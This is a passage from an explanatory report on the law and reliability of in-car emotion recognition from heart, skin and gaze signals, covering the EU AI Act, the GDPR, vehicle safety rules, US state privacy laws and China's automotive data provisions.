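Informed consent is difficult when a system is often wrong, because true descriptions of the same detector can make it sound good or bad. In the earlier example of a 70% detector and a driver who is angry for three minutes in an hour, a carmaker could truthfully advertise the detector as "70% accurate" or warn that about nine in ten of its anger alerts would be false. Most people would probably react differently to the two descriptions, and the second is closer to what they would experience.

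Drivers also can't tell from an average how well the system will work for them. Accuracy varied widely between people in several of the experiments described earlier. A carmaker could find out how accurate the system is for a new customer only by collecting ratings from that customer.

A fair notice might read: "This car uses your pulse and skin to guess whether you are tense. Most of its alerts will be wrong. Heat, talking and some medicines can cause mistakes." The notice should also say whether anyone else receives the guesses. A driver might accept these errors in a music feature but refuse if the guesses went to an insurer.

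A wrong estimate of a driver's emotion is still personal data. Article 5 of the GDPR requires companies to keep personal data accurate, and Article 16 lets people have errors corrected or add a statement to an incomplete record. A driver can rarely prove an estimate wrong. A company could reduce this problem by replacing "the driver was stressed" with "the system estimated high stress, with low confidence", which is true even if the estimate is wrong.

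### What people accept and the safety case for monitoring

In a 2015 survey of 2,068 British adults for the media researcher Andrew McStay, 50.6% were not comfortable with emotion detection in any form. Another 30.6% would accept it if the data could not identify them, and 8.2% would accept it even if the data could identify them. These results are a reason to process emotion data separately from drivers' names, which is difficult when a car is registered to one person.

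In 2016 the motoring federation FIA surveyed 12,000 people in 12 European countries about connected cars, and 91% wanted to be able to switch the connection off. The FIA was campaigning for drivers' control over their data, so it had an interest in that answer. But the result fits the small interview study by Berens and colleagues, in which some participants insisted on being able to switch an emotion-aware system off completely.

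Both large surveys are about a decade old, and neither asked specifically about heart or skin sensors in cars. People answering a questionnaire also don't have a working feature in front of them. They may become more willing once they find it useful, or less willing after repeated false alarms.

The case for monitoring drivers rests on preventing crashes, and it is strong for distraction. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, estimates that distraction contributes to 10% to 30% of road accidents in Europe, as Pappas reports in Carscoops' *Every New Car In Europe Now Spies On Your Face*. The Commission has also said that a package of vehicle safety measures, including driver monitoring and automatic emergency braking, could save 25,000 lives by 2038. The article credits that whole figure to driver monitoring, which would account for only part of it.

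Passengers and other road users also have an interest in whether the driver is looking at the road, but they have no say in whether the driver consents to monitoring. This is a good reason to make some monitoring compulsory. It does not automatically justify compulsory emotion recognition, because the experiments described earlier have not shown that responding to a driver's mood prevents crashes.

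### What the AI Act counts as emotion recognition

Article 3 of the AI Act defines an emotion recognition system as an AI system intended to identify or infer people's emotions or intentions from their biometric data. The Act defines biometric data more broadly than the GDPR does, because the data do not have to identify anyone. In *Draft Guidelines on the classification of high risk AI Annex III* (2026), the European Commission gives heartbeats, ECG and EEG as examples. It does not mention skin conductance there, but the definition covers physiological characteristics in general, so sweating should count as well.

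The definition may also cover systems that use no body sensors. The Commission treats the way a person types as biometric data, and the way a person steers and brakes is fairly similar. Liu and colleagues' model, which estimated emotions partly from steering and braking, might therefore count as emotion recognition even without the driver-facing camera that supplied its labels.

The word "intentions" widens the definition further. A model that used muscle signals to predict a driver's lane changes would arguably be inferring an intention, even though it would not estimate mood.

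The Act's definition of emotion recognition excludes physical states such as pain and fatigue. Mishcon de Reya's *Recital 18* reproduces this exclusion, which specifically mentions systems that detect fatigue in professional drivers to prevent accidents. The Commission's draft gives a similar example of a system outside the definition, in which cameras and motion detectors detect that a driver is falling asleep or has a sudden health problem, and the car then warns the driver or stops.

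The rules that apply depend on what the system is for, even though the same body signals respond to both fatigue and emotion. If two companies used the same wristband and similar software, one offering to detect fatigue and the other anger, only the second would have to follow the rules on emotion recognition.

Stress is a difficult case because it is missing from the Act's list of example emotions, which includes anger, sadness, excitement and satisfaction. But that list is not exhaustive. The European Commission wants a broad interpretation and warns companies not to avoid the rules by claiming to measure an "angry attitude" instead of anger. The *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) describe general monitoring of workers' stress as covered by the workplace ban. A carmaker that relabelled its stress detector a "workload monitor" would take a considerable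 legal risk, especially if its advertisements promised to calm the driver down.

The Commission also favours strict regulation because it doubts the scientific basis of these systems, which it describes as unreliable, unspecific and hard to generalise. The experiments described earlier support all three criticisms.

### The workplace ban

Since 2 February 2025, the AI Act has banned companies from selling or using AI to infer people's emotions at work or in education, except for medical or safety reasons. *EU AI Act spotlight on emotional recognition systems in the workplace* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) quotes the rule, Article 5(1)(f), which has no exception for workers who consent. Fines for breaking it can reach €35 million or 7% of a company's worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher.

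A driver's cab counts as a workplace. According to the law firm Freshfields, the Commission interprets the term to cover any setting where a person works. The Commission's 2025 guidelines also include self-employed people who work for an organisation, so a company could not avoid the ban by treating its drivers as contractors.

The safety exception is narrow. According to the European Commission, "safety" means protecting life and health, not property or profits, and an employer must show that the system is necessary and proportionate. General stress monitoring does not qualify, nor does a system meant to detect burnout. An employer would have a better argument for a system that detected acute panic in the driver of a petrol tanker and helped to stop the vehicle safely. The employer would still have to show that the system worked and that monitoring for fatigue or dangerous steering would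 be less effective.

On present evidence, an employer would find it hard to show that such a system is necessary for safety. Even Avramidis and colleagues' best results for reactions to individual events were only moderately better than guessing, so a system could miss most of the moments that matter.

Emotion recognition in a work vehicle may be illegal even if the employer never sees the results. Suppose a delivery van uses the driver's heart rate to choose music and sends nothing to the company. Read literally, the ban applies, because the system infers the emotions of someone at work for a reason that is neither medical nor safety-related. A carmaker might therefore have to disable the feature in vans and perhaps let employers disable it in company cars.

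### High-risk duties, notices and their dates

Emotion recognition that the Act does not ban is normally "high-risk", which means a company may sell it but must meet additional requirements. The Commission's draft gives the example of a smartwatch that uses heart rate to monitor the wearer's emotions and suggest ways to feel better. The watch would be high-risk even if only the wearer saw the results. An in-car system that did the same would presumably be high-risk too.

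The Act exempts some systems on its high-risk list if they perform only minor tasks, such as preparing information for a person to assess. But the exemption does not cover profiling, which means using personal data to evaluate someone's characteristics or predict their behaviour. Estimating a driver's mood from their heartbeat is almost certainly profiling.

A company that develops a high-risk system must manage its risks, keep technical records, allow for human oversight and state the system's accuracy in the instructions. Under Article 10, the training and testing data must also suit the setting in which people will use the system. A carmaker that trained and tested a model only on DEAP's seated viewers would struggle to meet that requirement.

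The EU AI Act sets no minimum accuracy for emotion recognition. Technical standards are supposed to give companies more detailed guidance, but most are late. By October 2026 only one of the standards for high-risk AI, on quality management, had appeared, according to European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025, since updated).

The delay is one reason why the EU postponed the high-risk rules. It did so through the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI and signed on 8 July 2026. The dates are now:

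| Rule | Applies from |
|---|---|
| Ban on inferring emotions at work | 2 February 2025 |
| Duty to tell people about emotion recognition | 2 August 2026 |
| High-risk rules for emotion recognition | 2 December 2027 |
| High-risk rules for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices | 2 August 2028 |

According to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, a company that has lawfully sold at least one unit of a model before the deadline can keep selling that model without meeting the new high-risk requirements, as long as the design does not change significantly. Car models often stay on sale for six or seven years, so a carmaker that introduced mood sensing in November 2027 could avoid these requirements for years, although a major software update might bring the system under them.

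The duty to inform people already applies. According to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard, the "deployer", the company or public body that uses the system, must tell people about it by the time they are first exposed to it. The duty also applies when a company records signals and analyses them later. Fines can reach €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*.

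Under the AI Act, a company need only tell people that the system is operating, not what it is for, so a sign reading "emotion recognition in use" would be enough. The GDPR partly fills this gap by requiring a company to explain why it is using someone's data.

The AI Act does not count someone as a deployer if they use AI for personal, non-professional purposes, so the owner of a private car has no duty to warn a friend who borrows it. If the carmaker runs the service from its own servers, it may be the deployer and have to tell the friend itself. Processing the recordings inside the car protects them best, but then perhaps nobody has that duty, and a borrower or passenger could be left without any notice under the Act.

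The Act also covers other information that a heartbeat can reveal. In the Commission's draft, software that uses biometric data to sort people by health is high-risk, so a feature that used ECGs to classify drivers by heart condition could be high-risk too. Sorting drivers by age or gender is not high-risk under the same rule, even though those traits can make it easier to identify the person an anonymous ECG came from.

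### Where vehicle law takes over

Before a carmaker can sell a new model in the EU, a national authority must approve it. This process, called type approval, covers safety equipment such as brakes, lights and driver warnings. The AI Act leaves most of the rules for AI safety components in vehicles to type-approval law, so that carmakers don't have to follow two overlapping systems. Section B of the Act's Annex I lists the product laws treated this way, including the two main vehicle regulations.

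Under this exemption, only a few articles of the Act apply to high-risk AI covered by Section B, as the European Commission explains in *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026). Most of those articles oblige the EU to take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes future vehicle rules. Until it does, the requirements do not bind the carmaker directly.

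But the exemption covers only safety components. A component can qualify because its purpose is to prevent harm or because its failure would endanger people. Comfort and convenience are not safety purposes. The Commission's draft gives a music recommender in a connected toy as an example of AI that is not a safety component. A lane assistant is one, because it could steer a car into a collision.

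A system that chose songs to suit a driver's mood would therefore remain under the AI Act's ordinary rules for emotion recognition. One that took over the steering when it detected rage would probably be a safety component and fall mainly under vehicle law. This creates an odd incentive for carmakers to give emotion estimates more control over the car, because less of the AI Act may then apply.

Breathing guides fall between wellness features and safety components. A carmaker would probably sell one as a wellness feature, but in Zepf and colleagues' simulator the guide that slowed people's breathing also increased crashes. The Commission counts false positives as a type of malfunction. If a system wrongly detected stress and started a distracting guide on a busy road, it might count as a safety component because of the danger it caused.

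This boundary is uncertain, partly because the Commission published its draft for consultation in May 2026, before the Omnibus narrowed the definition of a safety component. Features that only assist users or improve performance now fall outside the high-risk rules for products if their failure poses no risk to health or safety. It is also unclear which rules apply when a system is high-risk both as a safety component and as emotion recognition. The exemption refers only to safety components, so a cautious carmaker would assume that the rules on emotion recognition still apply.

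### A private car, a delivery fleet and a taxi platform

The table shows how these rules apply to specific uses, assuming that each system uses AI and biometric data and that vehicle law does not displace the AI Act.

| Setting | Use | Likely position under the AI Act |
|---|---|---|
| Private car | Choosing music from the driver's heart rate | Legal; high-risk rules from December 2027 |
| Private car | Warning a drowsy driver | Not emotion recognition |
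| Delivery fleet | Scoring drivers for anger or stress | Banned |
| Delivery fleet | Detecting fatigue to prevent crashes | Not emotion recognition |
| Delivery fleet | Detecting acute panic to stop the vehicle safely | Possibly within the safety exception, but high-risk |
| Taxi platform | Checking whether the driver is cheerful | Banned |
| Taxi platform | Estimating whether the passenger is satisfied | Legal; notice required now, high-risk rules from December 2027 |

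Until the end of 2027, the GDPR is the main law governing emotion recognition in private cars. A carmaker that collects heart data needs explicit consent, but it does not yet have to prove that the system meets the AI Act's standards.

The alerts to fleet managers discussed earlier would be illegal in the EU if they reported emotions. An alert about fatigue could be legal, but the GDPR would still apply. A firm that disciplined drivers based solely on an automatic fatigue score could break the GDPR's restrictions on automated decisions with serious effects.

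Article 7 of the EU's Platform Work Directive also bans digital labour platforms, including taxi platforms, from using automated monitoring or decision systems to process data about a worker's emotional or psychological state. The ban covers self-employed drivers as well as employees and, unlike the AI Act's ban, has no exception for safety. EU countries had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into their own laws.

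A passenger in a taxi is not at work, so the workplace ban does not protect them. The Commission's draft treats software that infers the emotions of call-centre customers as high-risk, and a taxi passenger's position is similar. But a cabin camera or microphone would often record the driver too, so the platform would have to ensure the system analysed only the passenger. The passenger would also need to know about the system by the start of the journey.

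### Distraction warnings in every new European car

The EU has required an advanced driver distraction warning system in newly approved car models since July 2024 and in every new car sold since 7 July 2026. The system tracks where the driver is looking, usually with an infrared camera, and mainly monitors glances towards the lower part of the cabin, which includes the central screen and the area where someone might hold a phone.

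According to Carscoops, the car must warn a driver who looks at that area for more than six seconds at speeds between 20 and 50 km/h, or for more than 3.5 seconds at higher speeds. A car travels about 83 metres in six seconds at 50 km/h, and about 97 metres in 3.5 seconds at 100 km/h. The warning must be visual and also use sound or touch. Drivers can switch the system off, but it comes back on when they restart the car, according to the American magazine Reason.

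The system estimates only where the driver is looking, so it is not emotion recognition. It warns drivers who watch the screen instead of the road, whatever their mood. Gaze is also much easier to estimate than mood, because researchers can check a gaze estimate by asking someone to look at a particular spot, but they have no comparable way to check an estimate of anger.

The system doesn't depend on consent. The law requires carmakers to install it, and the GDPR allows companies to process data to meet a legal obligation. That legal basis covers only what the obligation requires, so a carmaker that used the same camera to estimate mood would need a separate one.

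Article 6 of the General Safety Regulation prohibits the system from continuously recording or keeping any data beyond what it needs to work within a "closed loop". The data must not be available to third parties at any time, and the system must delete them immediately after processing. If carmakers follow these rules, an insurer cannot buy a record of how often a driver looked away from the road.

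According to the regulation's recitals, these systems should also work without biometric information, including facial recognition. "Biometric" must have a narrower meaning here than in the AI Act, since the Commission counts eye tracking as biometric data under that Act. The aim is probably to stop the camera from identifying the driver.

It is less clear who checks that carmakers comply. Reason notes that nobody has explained how the closed-loop rule will be enforced, and privacy advocates complain that there are no independent audits. Carscoops repeats a report, originally from the Belgian broadcaster VRT, that Volvo processes driver-monitoring data on secure cloud servers. That would be hard to reconcile with a closed loop, but the report is third-hand and doesn't establish which data leave the car.

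Some reviewers say that driver monitoring systems mistake ordinary blinking and head movements for drowsiness. Drivers who are annoyed by false alarms from a compulsory system with a fairly simple task are unlikely to be patient with one that misjudges their mood.

### American laws that could reach heart, skin and brain signals

The United States has no general federal privacy law. HIPAA, the main federal law on medical privacy, applies to organisations such as hospitals and health insurers but normally not to carmakers or wearable companies. The Driver Privacy Act of 2015 gives a car's owner or lessee control of the data in its crash recorder, but it doesn't cover heart readings sent to an app. Protection therefore depends largely on each state's law and how it defines the data.

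| State | Relevant data | Would it cover a driver's signals? |
|---|---|---|
| Illinois | Fingerprints, voiceprints, and scans of the eye, hand or face geometry | Probably not heartbeats or sweating, but perhaps a cabin camera |
| Washington | Health data, including vital signs and inferences about health | Probably heart data, and possibly stress estimates |
| Colorado | Biological and neural data used to identify someone | Only if the company uses them for identification |
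| California | Data from measuring the central or peripheral nervous system | EEG yes, skin conductance uncertain |

Illinois has the best-known biometric law because it lets individuals sue companies directly, for $1,000 or $5,000 in damages depending on the seriousness of the violation. The law defines biometric identifiers by a fixed list, written in 2008, that does not include heartbeats. It therefore might not cover a wristband that could identify its wearer by ECG, although it does apply to fingerprint scanners.

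Washington's My Health My Data Act comes closest to the GDPR's approach. A company needs consent to collect health data unless it needs the data to provide something the consumer has requested, and it needs a separate signed authorisation to sell the data. The law also covers health information that a company infers from other data, and people can sue under it. But it excludes people acting as employees, so it would protect an employed delivery driver on the drive home but not during deliveries.

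California and Colorado added neural data to their privacy laws in 2024. A court could reasonably decide either way on whether California's definition covers skin conductance. The definition covers measurements of the peripheral nervous system, which includes the nerves that control sweating, but it excludes information inferred from non-neural data, and a skin sensor measures sweat rather than nerve activity. Even if the law applies, it mainly lets people limit how a company uses sensitive data, whereas the GDPR would require explicit consent first.

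Connecticut and Montana have since adopted their own neural data rules. A carmaker selling one model across the country would have to follow several definitions of neural data or apply the strictest one everywhere.

### Action on driving data

Regulators have made more progress with driving data than with body signals. In January 2026, the Federal Trade Commission finalised an order that ended its case against General Motors (GM). For five years, GM may not give drivers' location and driving-behaviour data to consumer reporting agencies, which supply information to insurers and lenders. For 20 years, it must generally get drivers' express consent before collecting or sharing data from connected vehicles, and must let them obtain and delete their data.

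The order binds only GM, but other carmakers can see from it what the agency considers unfair. Selling a record of a driver's stress probably requires at least as much consent as selling a record of hard braking.

States have also acted. Texas sued GM in 2024 over the sale of driving data. In March 2025, California's privacy agency fined Honda $632,500, partly because it asked people for more information than necessary when they tried to exercise their privacy rights. This matters for consent because a right to refuse does little to protect people if it is hard to use. EPIC still concludes that the state laws, federal efforts and enforcement actions so far leave major gaps.

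### The unfinished impaired-driving rule

A US law passed in 2021 could lead to much more monitoring of drivers. It requires new cars to have technology that detects drivers who are impaired or have too much alcohol in their blood, and then prevents or limits use of the car. The detection must be passive and accurate, so a car could not require everyone to blow into a tube.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration was supposed to write the detailed rule by 2024 but now aims to finish it in 2027, after which carmakers would have time to adapt. Until then, American cars do not have to include the technology. Reason suggests that the delay may reflect uncertainty about how passive and accurate alcohol detection would work.

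Accuracy matters more for a system that blocks impaired drivers than for a distraction warning because a mistake could leave a sober person unable to drive. Suppose one trip in 1,000 involves an impaired driver and a system correctly classifies 99% of both impaired and sober drivers. In 100,000 trips, it would stop 99 impaired drivers and 999 sober ones. The prevented crashes might justify some errors, but the consequences would be serious for a sober driver stranded at night or fleeing danger.

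The law concerns impairment rather than emotion, but in June 2026 the agency asked for comments on a proposed study of a prototype that would combine the driver's gaze and heart rate variability with lane position and the time left before a possible collision. Heart rate variability is one of the main signals used in emotion recognition, so researchers would need to check that the system did not mistake an anxious driver for an impaired one.

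### China's rule on heart rhythm in cars

China's trial provisions on automotive data security, in force since October 2021, are one of the few legal texts that directly mention a driver's heart rhythm. They allow companies to collect biometric information such as fingerprints, voiceprints, faces and heart rhythm only to improve driving safety, and only when there is sufficient need.

A carmaker could argue for recording heart rhythm to detect a medical emergency, but not to choose music, even if the driver agreed, because the recording must also serve a safety purpose. For most other sensitive data, including location, the company needs the person's specific consent and must delete the data within ten working days if they ask.

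The provisions also encourage carmakers to process data inside the vehicle and to collect nothing on each journey unless the driver opts in. Resetting the choice for each journey would help someone who borrows the car, because the owner's earlier choice would not carry over to them. However, the rules restrict companies more clearly than they restrict the state, so they offer less reassurance to a driver who is mainly worried about the police.
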